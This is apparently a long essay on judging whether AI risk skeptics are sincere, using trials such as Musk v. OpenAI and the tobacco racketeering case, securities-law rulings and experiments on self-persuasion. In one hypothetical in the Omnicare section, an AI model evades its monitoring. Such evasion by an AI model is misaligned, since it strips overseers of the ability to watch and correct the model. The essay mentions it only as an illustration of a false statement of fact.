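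In the passage reproduced by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI lawsuits, she wrote only that the notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive". She was deciding whether a jury should hear the claim, not whether it was true. Someone who read only The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial* would think the journal contained a confession. The article dropped "could be read to" and reported that the entries "suggest Brockman intended to deceive". It also reported that Brockman had called his public commitment to the nonprofit "a lie", though he had written only that it would have been a lie in certain circumstances.

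At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo focused on the billion dollars. According to Local News Matters, Brockman testified that an outcome of that size would have made all the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company's For-Profit Pivot* reports that he described the diary entry as an expression of frustration, "not a plan". Molo pointed out that Brockman's stake was now worth close to $30 billion and asked whether he had given back the other $29 billion, which he had not.

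The size of Brockman's stake in 2026 is weak evidence of what he wanted in 2017, when nobody could have known what OpenAI would be worth. The diary entry is better evidence. It shows that he was thinking about personal wealth while weighing up the company's structure, but not that wealth mattered more to him than the mission. In OpenAI's extracts, he also worried about how to raise enough money to build advanced AI at all, which would have been a reason to prefer a for-profit company even if he had wanted nothing for himself.

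### Musk's motives, and a verdict about dates

OpenAI made the same kind of argument about Musk. Two days before jury selection, he texted Brockman about settling. When Brockman suggested dropping claims, Musk replied that by the end of the week he and Altman would be "the most hated men in America". OpenAI's lawyers called this a threat and wanted to show it to the jury as evidence of his real motive for suing, but Gonzalez Rogers refused. Local News Matters reports that she thought they should have raised it when Musk was on the stand, whereas The Next Web says that messages about a settlement were inadmissible.

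The text shows that Musk was angry and wanted to frighten Brockman into settling. He could have been trying to damage a competitor, as OpenAI claims, or he could have really believed that its leaders had stolen a charity. People often threaten those they think cheated them. A message sent during a negotiation is meant to influence the other side, so it is poor evidence of why the sender is negotiating.

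Older notes are more useful. On a call in September 2017, Musk talked about turning the nonprofit into something "essentially philanthropic" that was also a company, and said that they must not "lose moral high ground". This makes it harder to believe that he objected to all for-profit structures. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that he testified at the trial that he had no objection to for-profit AI companies as such, only to turning a charity into one. In the 2017 notes, he agrees that the nonprofit should survive "in some form", which fits that position fairly well but also fits the structure OpenAI eventually adopted.

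No jury weighed any of this. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The finding was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims (Associated Press, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original structure (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal.

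On a later web page, OpenAI wrote that the jury had found against Musk "after carefully weighing all the evidence", and that jealousy and regret had motivated his lawsuits. The jury had neither rejected Musk's account of Brockman's motives nor accepted OpenAI's account of Musk's, although a reader of that page could easily think it had done either. Musk's lawyers likewise cannot treat the January ruling as a finding that Brockman lied.

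The case was about whether OpenAI's founders had been honest with a donor and faithful to a mission, not about skepticism of AI risk. The judge did not want the trial to become a debate about AI's dangers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). The billion-dollar entry would be weak evidence of why Brockman later gave money to Leading the Future, because he wrote it eight years before the donation and it has nothing to do with regulation. It also doesn't show how dangerous he thinks AI is.

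### What private messages exist from AI skeptics

No widely reported private message shows that a prominent AI risk skeptic, such as Jensen Huang, David Sacks, Yann LeCun or Gary Marcus, fears the dangers they dismiss in public. This is only slight evidence that they are sincere, because hardly any of their private correspondence about AI risk has come out. The Fox messages became public because Dominion sued over what the hosts had broadcast, and nobody has brought a comparable case over a claim that AI is safe.

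The closest things to such messages concern other questions. Nathan Leamer's texts about who paid for Build American AI do not discuss the dangers of AI. The account of Mark Zuckerberg's 2014 meeting with Musk comes from a journalist, not from released messages. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes a private argument he witnessed between Musk and Larry Page, one of Google's founders. He writes that Page defended digital life as the natural next step in evolution and accused Musk of being "specieist" for favouring humans. If Tegmark remembers it accurately, Page was not secretly frightened. But Tegmark is a friend of Musk's recalling a conversation at a party, and Page has said little in public to compare it with.

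More private messages have come out from people who take the danger seriously, and they mostly match what those people say in public. Internal Tech Emails reprints one from January 2016 in which Demis Hassabis of DeepMind warned Musk that OpenAI's plan to share its research openly was "actually very dangerous". Hassabis had an interest in discouraging a competitor, but the email is still some evidence against the theory that executives invented such fears for lawmakers and investors, because neither group was reading it.

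Brockman's journal contains an argument in the other direction. He noted that Musk would not put up billions of his own money or give up his plans for Mars, and asked why not, if Musk "really thinks that AGI is gonna happen first" and change everything. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can match people across most kinds of work. Brockman was using Musk's spending to test his sincerity, which is reasonable because spending money shows more commitment than talking. But Musk may have believed in AGI and simply doubted that OpenAI could build it. He told the founders at about that time that they would never raise the money they needed.

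Sutskever's reply to the Hassabis email shows how a private message can reveal why someone takes a public position. He told Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything in the meantime was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered, "Yup." OpenAI had publicly presented openness as a benefit to humanity, and here two of its founders agreed that it also helped with hiring. Sutskever wrote in the same email that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and he did not say that he disbelieved the public reason.

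## What courts have concluded about state of mind

Neither Dominion's case against Fox nor Musk's case against OpenAI ended with a finding about what anyone believed. Some lawsuits do produce such a finding. If a claim depends on scienter, the legal term for a guilty state of mind such as knowing that a statement is false, a judge or jury has to decide whether the defendant had it. They apply a stated standard of proof, after each side has cross-examined the other's witnesses and had a chance to put quoted documents back into context.

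### The racketeering case against the tobacco companies

In 1999 the US government sued nine cigarette makers and two industry bodies under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), which Congress had passed mainly to fight organised crime. The government alleged that they had conspired for decades to deceive the public about whether smoking causes disease, whether nicotine is addictive, whether secondhand smoke is harmful and whether "light" cigarettes are safer. It also accused them of marketing to young people and destroying documents. Each mailing or broadcast that furthers a fraud can count as a separate act of racketeering, and the government listed 148 such acts.

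Judge Gladys Kessler heard the case without a jury. The trial began in September 2004 and lasted nine months, with live testimony from 84 witnesses, written testimony from 162 and almost 14,000 exhibits. The record was still incomplete. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the court had sanctioned Philip Morris before the trial for destroying evidence, and had found violations by eleven people "at the highest corporate level".

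In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), Judge Kessler of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that the tobacco companies had run a scheme to defraud smokers. She rejected one accusation, that they had deliberately chosen not to sell less hazardous cigarettes. In *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld most of her ruling but ordered her to dismiss two industry bodies from the case.

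The government had to prove specific intent to defraud, not only that the companies' statements were false. The appeal judges said a court must consider what the people who made, ordered or approved a statement had in mind. Direct evidence of intent is rare, and a judge may infer intent from the circumstances.

Sometimes the government could match a warning to a later denial. In 1971 Joseph Cullman, the president of Philip Morris, said in a televised interview that cigarettes were no hazard to pregnant women or their babies. Two years earlier the company's head of research, Helmut Wakeham, had given him information that contradicted this. Here the same man received the warning and made the denial, a link that researchers studying ExxonMobil's documents usually could not show. But Cullman might have read Wakeham's information and not believed it.

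Testimony about what people said inside the company made that less likely. William Farone, a scientist at Philip Morris for 18 years, told the court he had never talked with a scientist there who said that smoking doesn't cause disease. When he discussed the evidence with executives, they talked about how the company should respond and did not dispute the science. He added that the company had hired him in 1976 to help develop a less hazardous cigarette, which he took as an admission that the existing ones made people ill. That last point is weaker, since a company might want a safer cigarette just because its customers are worried.

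Kessler also had a letter in which William Kloepfer, who ran public relations at the Tobacco Institute, warned the institute's president that the industry might face a finding that it was making "false or misleading statements to promote the sale of cigarettes". The letter alone is ambiguous, because Kloepfer could have feared an unfair finding. Farone's testimony and decades of research reports make that innocent reading less plausible.

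For most of the statements, Kessler relied on a pattern in which the company's research repeatedly led to the same conclusion, staff accepted it in internal memos, and a chief executive or someone of similar rank then told the public the opposite. The appeal judges held that a court may infer from this pattern that the speaker intended to defraud, even without proof that the speaker received the memos. Kessler thought it "absurd to believe" that such senior people did not know their statements were false.

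The inference gets stronger as the reports accumulate. If an executive had an even chance of missing any one report, and each miss was independent, the chance of missing all ten would be about one in a thousand. The misses would not be quite independent, because an executive who never reads anything from the laboratory will miss all ten. But Kessler and the appeal judges agreed that reckless disregard for the truth was enough, so an executive who took care not to find out could also be liable.

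The verdict is slightly weaker evidence of lying than people often suppose, because a court could call someone reckless even if he sincerely believed what he said. He may have kept a belief that suited his interests by avoiding unwelcome reports. In the tobacco case, the evidence that executives knew the truth was strong enough that this hardly matters, but in a closer case a finding of recklessness would not establish disbelief.

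### The defence of honest opinion

The tobacco companies argued that their statements about secondhand smoke were opinions offered in good faith. They said that scientists had reached no consensus that it was dangerous until the Surgeon General's 1986 report, and that some experts still doubted the danger after that.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit rejected this argument because what mattered was what the companies themselves knew. In 1980 a Philip Morris scientist reviewed a paper that found secondhand smoke damaged nonsmokers' airways. He found "little to criticize" and thought the paper could be very damaging to the industry. The Tobacco Institute also told the public that a 1981 study linking secondhand smoke to lung cancer contained a statistical error. Kessler found that industry consultants had told the Institute and two of the companies that the study was correct and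 that the Institute knew there was no such error.

This reasoning is useful for AI because a court considering fraud doesn't need a cut-off date like the ones Supran and Oreskes used. People can lie about an open question by claiming more confidence than they have. But proving such a lie requires evidence of the speaker's own opinion, and when a field is divided, it is easier to believe that the speaker sincerely sided with the optimists.

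The companies had also hidden their part in research and statements about secondhand smoke. The judges accepted that firms often conceal their support for favourable research without meaning to defraud anyone. They said only that concealment for so long, on so controversial a subject, was "at the very least consistent with" knowing that the statements were false. The scientist's review and the consultants' reports are much stronger evidence of that knowledge.

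The companies said the dispute over addiction was about the word's meaning, because scientists had changed their definition and the industry had kept the older, narrower one. But in 1963 the general counsel of Brown & Williamson had written in a confidential memo that the company was selling "nicotine, an addictive drug". That makes it hard for the company to argue that the word didn't apply. The memo is weaker evidence of what the chief executive of Philip Morris, a different company, believed when he testified in 1997 that cigarettes were no more addictive than Gummi Bears. The court had other evidence against him, including a 1981 article in which a Philip Morris executive wrote that the body "builds up a requirement" for cigarettes.

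The appeal judges could overturn Kessler's findings of fact only if those findings were clearly wrong, even if they would have decided the case differently themselves. So the 2009 ruling is good authority on how a court may infer intent, but it isn't a second, independent verdict on what the executives knew.

### A company's intent and its officers' intent

The companies also objected that Kessler had sometimes written as if a company had a single mind. Suppose a chemist knows that a product is dangerous, and a press officer who has never met the chemist writes that it is safe. If a court combines what they know, the company has lied even though no one in it has. Lawyers call this theory "collective intent".

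The appeal judges were "dubious" of the theory that a company can intend to defraud even if no particular employee did. An earlier case had allowed courts to pool what different employees know, but had held that a company's wrongful intent must come from particular employees. The judges didn't have to rule on the theory, because Kessler had also found that senior executives knew their statements were false. Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris, then asked the U.S. Supreme Court in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2010) whether a company can intend to defraud when no evidence shows that any particular person in it did. The Court declined to hear the case in *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States* (2010). That left the question open, because refusing a case doesn't mean agreeing with the lower court's decision.

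Outside court, too, anyone who accuses an AI company of lying needs to name someone who knew a statement was false and either made it or approved a colleague making it.

### People v. Exxon Mobil

New York State sued ExxonMobil in 2018 and lost. Judge Barry Ostrager decided *People v Exxon Mobil Corp* (2019) in the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court. The trial addressed a much narrower issue than the slogan "#ExxonKnew", which protesters had carried on a banner on the courthouse steps.

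ExxonMobil used two figures to plan for future climate policy. It used a "proxy cost of carbon" to estimate how much such policies would reduce demand for oil and gas. In developed countries, this figure approached $60 per ton of emissions in 2030 and $80 in 2040. The other figure was what a particular project would have to pay for its own emissions, and it was generally lower. In Alberta, for example, planners used the local tax, which applied to only part of a project's emissions. The state claimed that ExxonMobil had led investors to think the two figures were the same, mainly in two reports from March 2014. In its complaint, the state described a "longstanding fraudulent scheme" that people at the highest levels had approved.

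The state made four claims. Two were for fraud, which requires proof of scienter and proof that somebody relied on the false statement. The other two, under a securities law called the Martin Act and a related statute, require neither. The state dropped both fraud claims after the court had heard all the evidence. Ostrager then had to decide only whether the company's statements about these costs were materially misleading, that is, in a way that would matter to a reasonable investor (Larson, 2019, *Exxon Mobil Beats New York's Climate-Change Accounting Case*). He found that the state had not proved that they were.

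He therefore never had to decide whether anyone at ExxonMobil meant to deceive. He did write that the fraud claims would have failed too, which follows because the state would have had to prove intent as well as a misleading statement. But if a fraud claim fails because nobody has shown a misleading statement, the failure is not evidence of what the speakers were thinking.

Some of his other findings do bear on sincerity. Ostrager believed all ten current and former employees who gave evidence. Those who appeared in person swore that they knew of no scheme to mislead investors about how the company managed climate risk. This is a serious point in ExxonMobil's favour on that subject, but it doesn't extend to what Mobil's advertising staff thought about global warming in 1997.

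The trial also showed how context can change the meaning of a document. Some employees had written "GHG proxy costs" (GHG stands for greenhouse gas), conflating the two figures that the company said were separate. The state emphasized this, but Ostrager was not surprised that different planning groups used loose language. The state also pointed out that ExxonMobil had partly aligned the figures in June 2014, less than three months after publishing the reports. But the company had been considering the change for at least four years before the reports came out, which makes the change look less like a quiet attempt to fix a deception.

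Even if a statement had been deliberately false, the court might have found that it didn't matter to investors. The only Wall Street analyst who testified for the state did not read the 2014 reports until about a year after they appeared and did not recall learning anything new from them. Ostrager added that no reasonable investor would rely on speculative costs 20 or 30 years away.

Both sides made too much of the verdict. In *Exxon Mobil Corp. v. Healey*, Anderson (2020), writing for ExxonMobil, told a federal appeals court that the verdict had "exonerated" the company. That is fair for the claims at trial, but The Washington Times (2019) called the ruling a "devastating defeat" for the whole "Exxon knew" campaign. Ostrager, the judge, wrote that this was "a securities fraud case, not a climate change case". E&E News' *N.Y. loses 'round one,' but fight against Big Oil isn't over* quotes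 an organiser from the campaign group 350.org, who said the case had always been about much more than investor fraud. That may have been true for her, but the state asked the judge to decide only whether there was investor fraud.

### How a sincere opinion can mislead

Neither the Martin Act nor the federal law on selling new shares requires proof that the defendant meant to deceive. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015) explains how the federal law applies to opinions. Omnicare supplied medicines to nursing homes and received payments from drug manufacturers. In the registration statement it had to file before selling shares to the public, it said it believed its contracts were legal. The government later sued, alleging that the payments were kickbacks. Pension funds that had bought the shares then sued Omnicare,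 without accusing anyone of dishonesty.

A buyer can sue if a registration statement contains an untrue statement of fact. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a sincere opinion doesn't become an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. If a chief executive says "our TVs have the highest resolution on the market" and a rival has just released a sharper one, the statement is false, even if the mistake was innocent. If she says "I believe our TVs have the highest resolution" and does believe it, her statement is true. But anyone who states an opinion asserts one fact, that they hold it, so if she knows her televisions are second best, she has made a false statement about her own mind.

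A buyer can also sue if the company leaves out a fact that investors needed to avoid being misled. Omnicare argued that a sincere opinion could never mislead in this way. According to the ABA Journal's *Misleading corporate statements of opinion can be basis for investor suits*, Kagan saw "more than a kernel of truth" in this, but replied that investors may reasonably take an opinion to imply something about how the speaker formed it. In her examples, summarized on JD Supra, Omnicare might be liable if it had called its contracts legal against its lawyers' advice, or while knowing that the government disagreed.

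The rule doesn't require a company to mention every fact against its opinion, since investors understand that people weigh competing facts before forming one. Courts must also consider caveats and surrounding text, and Omnicare had included some warnings about how the authorities might interpret the law. The justices sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether Omnicare had misled anyone.

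Suppose an AI company about to sell shares writes in its registration statement, "We believe our systems pose no serious danger to the public." The facts below are also invented, and the outcomes assume that the statement would matter to a reasonable investor.

| What happened inside the company | Likely outcome under Omnicare |
|---|---|
| The executives privately thought the systems were dangerous | A false statement of fact, about their own belief |
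| They thought the systems were safe, but did not mention that their safety team had tested the newest model and advised against releasing it | Probably misleading by omission |
| They thought the systems were safe after weighing 38 reassuring tests against 2 worrying ones | Probably not misleading |
| They thought the systems were safe but had never tested them | Possibly misleading, if investors would assume that the company had run tests |

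In the second case, the executives may have persuaded themselves to discount the bad results because they wanted the sale to succeed, or they may have had sound technical reasons for disagreeing with their staff. Their motive makes no difference, because investors would have assumed that the company's own experts supported the statement. If the company had added "because none of our models has ever evaded its monitoring", and one had, it would have made a false statement of fact even if its executives had never heard about the incident.

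The law in Omnicare covers registration statements, so it would not apply to the same sentence in a podcast. Reporters can still draw the same distinction. Saying "She believes it, but she left out her own company's test results" is often fairer than saying "she is lying", and it takes much less evidence.

### Purpose, mixed motives and pretext

Courts have separate tests for why an organisation acted, which they developed mostly in cases against public bodies. In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), a developer wanted to build homes for people on low and moderate incomes in a mostly white suburb of Chicago, and the village refused to rezone the land. The Supreme Court said that the plaintiffs had to show that racial discrimination was a motivating factor in the refusal, but not that it was the only one. It suggested several places to look for evidence:

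- whether the decision affects one group more heavily than others
- the history behind it
- the sequence of events that led up to it
- any departure from the body's usual procedures or criteria
- what the members said at the time, in meetings, minutes or reports

The plaintiffs lost. The village had zoned the land for single-family houses since 1959, long before the developer applied, and it had handled the application in the usual way.

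This list could be applied to a trade association that starts telling the public that AI is safe. The campaign's effect would be weak evidence of motive, because almost any successful argument against regulation helps AI companies, no matter who makes it or why. A departure from procedure could be stronger evidence. If a technical committee normally checks the association's scientific claims, and the directors bypassed it the week after a lawmaker introduced a bill, they were probably thinking more about the bill than about the science, though they might also have been in a hurry.

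In 1977 the Supreme Court decided *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle*, a case about mixed motives. An Ohio school board had refused to rehire a teacher, Fred Doyle, because, it said, he had told a radio station about a memo on teachers' dress and had made obscene gestures at pupils. The Constitution protected only what he told the radio station. The justices held that Doyle had to show that this protected speech was a substantial or motivating factor in the board's decision. The board could then defend itself by showing that it would have made the same decision anyway.

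The legal question resembles asking what Mark Zuckerberg would have said about AI if he had owned no technology company, but courts also have a rule about who must prove the answer. If an accuser showed that profit was a substantial reason for a company's campaign against an AI bill, the company would have to prove that it would have opposed the bill anyway. It might point to similar bills it fought even though they would have cost it nothing. Courts need this rule because they must decide the case even when the evidence is inconclusive, whereas a historian can leave the question open.

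The third case, *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), is about pretext. In 2018 the US Commerce Secretary, Wilbur Ross, decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal records showed that Ross had begun working to add the question soon after taking office, and that his staff had looked for another department willing to request it and had helped produce the Justice Department's letter. A 5–4 majority of the Supreme Court concluded that the stated reason seemed to have been "contrived".

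The majority did not say what the real reason was. The order of events was enough to show that the Voting Rights Act did not explain the decision. If a company's emails showed that it decided in March to fight an audit law and asked its lawyers in April to think of an objection, the objection would look like a pretext. But the emails might not show whether the company was worried about costs, embarrassed by its test results or convinced that audits don't work.

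The justices also accepted that an official may have unstated reasons alongside a genuine stated one. An accusation of pretext fails if the stated reason contributed to the decision, even if the official cared more about another reason. The ruling concerned a government agency, which has a legal duty to explain its decisions. A private company usually has no such duty, so giving a false reason for opposing a bill is not by itself unlawful.

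### Why lobbying cases seldom reach motive

US law largely protects attempts to influence government, whatever the motive. The main precedent is *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961). Railroads had paid for a publicity campaign to turn the public and lawmakers against the trucking industry, and had disguised much of it as the work of independent groups. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not forbid the campaign, even if the railroads' only purpose was to destroy their competitors. This ruling and a second one from 1965 established the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, which courts have since applied well beyond antitrust.

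In the tobacco case, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit explained that the doctrine does not protect deliberate falsehoods or activity that was never really meant to influence government. The judges added that the companies would have had a better argument if their statements had been false by accident. Even so, Kessler had excluded six alleged acts of racketeering, all testimony to Congress, and the appeal judges saw no need to decide whether she was right.

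Super PAC advertisements and campaigns against state AI bills would often be lawful under this doctrine even if greed were the sponsors' only motive, though other laws may require the sponsors to identify themselves. Opponents therefore have few ways to sue over such campaigns and obtain documents through discovery, which is one reason so little private correspondence from AI skeptics has become public. The doctrine also means that one can infer almost nothing about an AI lobbying group's motives from the absence of a court ruling against it.

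### Choosing a standard of proof

The meaning of a verdict depends on the legal standard behind it. Federal law let Omnicare's investors sue without alleging any dishonesty, while the tobacco case required intent or recklessness. The required strength of proof also differs. Most civil plaintiffs, including New York in the ExxonMobil case, must show that their account is more likely than not to be true. Dominion would have needed "clear and convincing" evidence about the state of mind of the people responsible at Fox. Prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

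Rough numbers help to show how the three standards differ, although courts don't attach exact ones to the higher two. Suppose a reader initially thinks a speaker is four times as likely to be honest as to be lying, and takes the standards to mean probabilities of more than 50%, at least 75% and at least 95%. The evidence would need a likelihood ratio above 4 for the first, 12 for the second and 76 for the third. The professor's private admission in the earlier worked example had a ratio of 15 against interested belief. If that were the only alternative to lying, the admission would be enough for a civil court but far too weak for a criminal one.

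A defendant's win in a civil case does not show that it was honest, because the plaintiff loses even if the evidence makes lying 45% probable. Settlements establish even less about what a defendant knew. The cigarette companies had settled with 46 states before the racketeering trial, but the findings about what their executives knew came from Kessler's ruling. Her order also helped later researchers. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al*, it required the companies to keep their internal documents from US smoking and health lawsuits public for 15 years.

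Historians and journalists don't have to meet any court's standard. They can use evidence that a judge would exclude, and write about people who died before anyone could sue them. But they should tell readers how sure they are. Evidence that makes it 60% likely that an executive lied is enough to win most civil cases, but a reporter who wrote that every such executive lied would be wrong about four in ten. With that evidence, the reporter can fairly write that an executive "probably lied", but not that the documents prove it.

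## Experiments and surveys on sincere belief that follows interest

A court can sometimes find that an executive knew a statement was false, but not if his stake in the company has led him to believe it. Archives seldom show what caused a belief, because nobody can observe what the same person would have believed without the stake. Experimenters can approximate that comparison by assigning people a side or a stake at random, so that the groups differ beforehand only by chance, and then asking everyone what they think.

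### Taking sides in a lawsuit

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues, reports the best-known experiment of this kind. Two people play the parties to a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist is suing a driver for $100,000. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real case in Texas, and each knows the other has read them. Each guesses how much a judge awarded on that evidence, with a small bonus for a close guess, and says what settlement a neutral person would consider fair. They then have half an hour to settle, and both pay legal fees for every five minutes without agreement.

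The researchers varied only the order of events, as Autor (2006) explains in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. Some pairs learned their roles before reading the case. The others learned theirs only after reading it and writing down their judgements. Pairs who knew their roles from the start disagreed more about what was fair and settled less often. Autor's explanation is that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made.

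In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment on computers and found a much smaller effect in the same direction. They counted this as a successful replication, although one of their statistical tests favoured the hypothesis that knowing one's role made no difference to settlement.

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports a later version of the experiment, designed to remove the bias. Forty-nine pairs of business students received the same case, and all of them knew their roles from the start. In the ordinary condition, the plaintiffs' guesses about the judge's award were on average $21,783 higher than the defendants', and 65% of pairs settled. In the other condition, students had to list the weaknesses of their own case before guessing. The gap there was $4,676, and 96% of pairs settled.

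Warning people about the bias had not worked in the group's earlier research. People who were warned expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. So an executive who says "of course I own shares, and I try to allow for that" has probably done little to correct her judgement. She would do better to write out the strongest case against her own position.

The people in these experiments played litigants, who stood to gain from winning. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, tested advocates instead. In his classes, 391 law students worked in groups of three to act out a Supreme Court hearing about insider trading. One student argued for the government, one argued for the defendant and one acted as judge. Afterwards, more than half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would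 win. Fewer than 20% of those who had argued for the defendant did, and the students acting as judges fell in between. Most of the students had known their roles for 40 minutes or less. In two of the classes, Spamann reminded half the students that they were no longer advocates and should answer as neutral observers, but this made no detectable difference.

### Debaters who came to believe their side

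Law students in a classroom have little to gain or lose from the result. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) looked for the same effect among people who care a great deal about winning. They studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions between 2019 and 2021. The organisers randomly assigned each team a side and gave it 15 minutes to prepare, with no research allowed. The 19 motions included ones on free movement in the European Union and the regulation of big technology companies.

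Just before each debate, the debaters estimated the probability that certain factual claims were true. They also estimated how likely their side was to win in the other rooms, where different teams were debating the same motion. Leaving out their own room kept confidence in their own skill from affecting the estimate. They could win money for accurate answers, so they had a reason to report what they believed.

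At the start of the competitions, the debaters who would later argue for a motion and those who would argue against it had the same average beliefs about the facts. After 15 minutes of preparation, the two sides' estimates differed by about 7 percentage points on the factual claims and 6 points on which side would win in other debates, with each side's estimates favoring its own position. Schwardmann and colleagues call this self-persuasion, meaning that people who have to argue for a position come to believe it more.

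After an hour of debate the gap remained, at about 5 points on the facts and 8 on which side would win, although debaters at the online competitions could name more arguments for the other side than before. The shift in factual beliefs was still about 80% as large when the researchers asked again on the second day, at the end of the preliminary rounds. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 had no clear effect. Experienced debaters shifted about half as much on the facts as less experienced ones, but just as much on which side would win.

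The effect is real but modest. The 7 points are the gap between two opposing sides, and each side moved about equally, so a typical debater ended up three or four points from a neutral person. That is too little to move someone from serious fear of AI to Jensen Huang's 0%. The shift also varied widely by topic. On a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, the shift in factual beliefs was more than three times the average. Nobody has measured the shift for a motion about AI catastrophe.

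### Why self-persuasion leaves no confession

In the survey before each debate, the debaters weren't trying to win over the researchers who read it, and they lost money if they shaded their answers. Their answers still leaned towards the side they were about to argue. A historian who found these surveys would see that each debater's private opinions supported the public ones, and would reasonably conclude that the debater was sincere. Only the survey from the start of the competition would suggest that the belief had changed, and few executives leave a comparable record of what they believed earlier.

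Self-persuasion might also leave traces in the arguments people collect. Before the debates, 57% of the arguments that the online debaters could think of favoured their own side, and Schwardmann and colleagues found that this imbalance partly explained the change in belief. A company with the same imbalance might have a file of rebuttals to every alarming paper and no attempt to check the reassuring ones. A cynic preparing for a hearing would keep the same file, though, so it would be evidence of one-sided work but not of whether the person had come to believe the result.

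The experiments leave some doubt about whether wanting to win biases people at all. Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "motivated reasoning" because other research has found that the bias continues after people give up the role and no longer have a reason to favour that side. They may simply have collected arguments for one conclusion and then judged the question by the arguments that came to mind. If so, a salary matters mostly because it determines which arguments someone works on all day, and an unpaid campaigner who spent as many hours on one side, including the side that warns about AI, would become just as biased.

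Believing one's own side also seems to help. Debaters whose opinions happened to match the side they drew got higher scores from the judges, which is one reason even a campaign run purely for money might prefer speakers who believe what they say.

### From an afternoon to a career

Competitive debaters have no financial stake in whether the European Union keeps free movement. An experiment by Chen and Gesche, cited by Schwardmann and colleagues, comes closer to testing a financial interest. Some of its 99 participants received a commission for recommending a particular investment to someone else. Those who had earned the commission were about 17 percentage points more likely to choose the same investment for themselves, which suggests that they had come to think it was good.

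A field study compared squatters who received legal title to their land with squatters who did not. The reasons some received title had little to do with their opinions, and those who did became more favourable to free markets. Their new interest as landowners may have changed what they believed, but owning land may also have taught them something about markets that the others had no chance to learn. Similarly, a person who joins an AI company learns things that outsiders don't know.

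Paying people more to say something does not necessarily make them more likely to believe it. In a 1959 study, Festinger and Carlsmith paid people to tell others that a boring task was enjoyable. Compared with people who got nothing, those who got $1 later rated the task 1.8 points higher on an 11-point scale, while those who got $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher. The usual explanation is that $20 was enough to justify the statement, so people who got only $1 had to find another reason and decided that the task wasn't so bad. The study was small and is old. If its result applies here, a huge fee for one speech might change a scientist's mind less than an ordinary salary for work she is proud of.

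In *Upset but (almost) correct*, Verrina (2023) retested a well-known claim that people convince themselves others are selfish so that they can be selfish in return. With a larger sample than the original study, he did not find the effect, and if anything, beliefs leaned slightly the other way. Schwardmann and colleagues found effects about a fifth as large as the average in comparable laboratory studies. They suspect that journals prefer striking results and that laboratory researchers pick topics on which opinions move easily.

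None of these experiments lasted nearly as long as a career. Ten years in a job might change a person's beliefs far more than 15 minutes of preparation, since colleagues repeat the same arguments and people who disagree tend to leave. However, Spamann found no sign that the gap grew over a few days. It was smaller in a class that learned its roles five days ahead than in classes that learned them on the day, though the classes also differed in other ways. People who spend years in a laboratory also get feedback that debaters never get, such as watching a safeguard fail.

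The biggest difference is that people choose their careers. According to Spamann, practising lawyers predict better results for their own clients than the evidence warrants, but they may have taken those clients because they already liked the case. Likewise, someone who thinks AI will kill everyone is less likely to apply for a job building it. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, mention career selection as one reason AI researchers might give low estimates of the danger. Like selection by funders, career selection would produce a workforce of sincere skeptics without changing anyone's mind.

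### Yampolskiy on conflicts of interest

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes the fullest argument that interests bias AI researchers in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). He writes that people find it very difficult to accept that their product may be unsafe when their careers, reputations, funding and stock options depend on developing it unimpeded. He says they fear that any concession could lead to costly safety work, a moratorium or even a ban. He compares them to the tobacco and oil companies, and adds that any ethics panel would flag the conflict of interest.

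He is right that the conflict exists, and the experiments make his account of the psychology plausible. But he offers no evidence that any particular researcher's opinion would be different without the stake. The closest he comes is an anecdote about a paper he co-wrote on people deliberately building malicious AI. Some senior researchers contacted him and his co-author, worried about how such a paper might affect the development and funding of AI research. Their worry is good evidence that an interest affected what they wanted others to publish, but they could have had it whether they thought the paper was right or wrong.

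The tobacco comparison also fits poorly with Yampolskiy's description of the skeptics as "very smart, ethical human beings". The court in the racketeering case found that tobacco executives knew the truth and denied it. The researchers Yampolskiy describes sound more like the debaters, who believed what they said.

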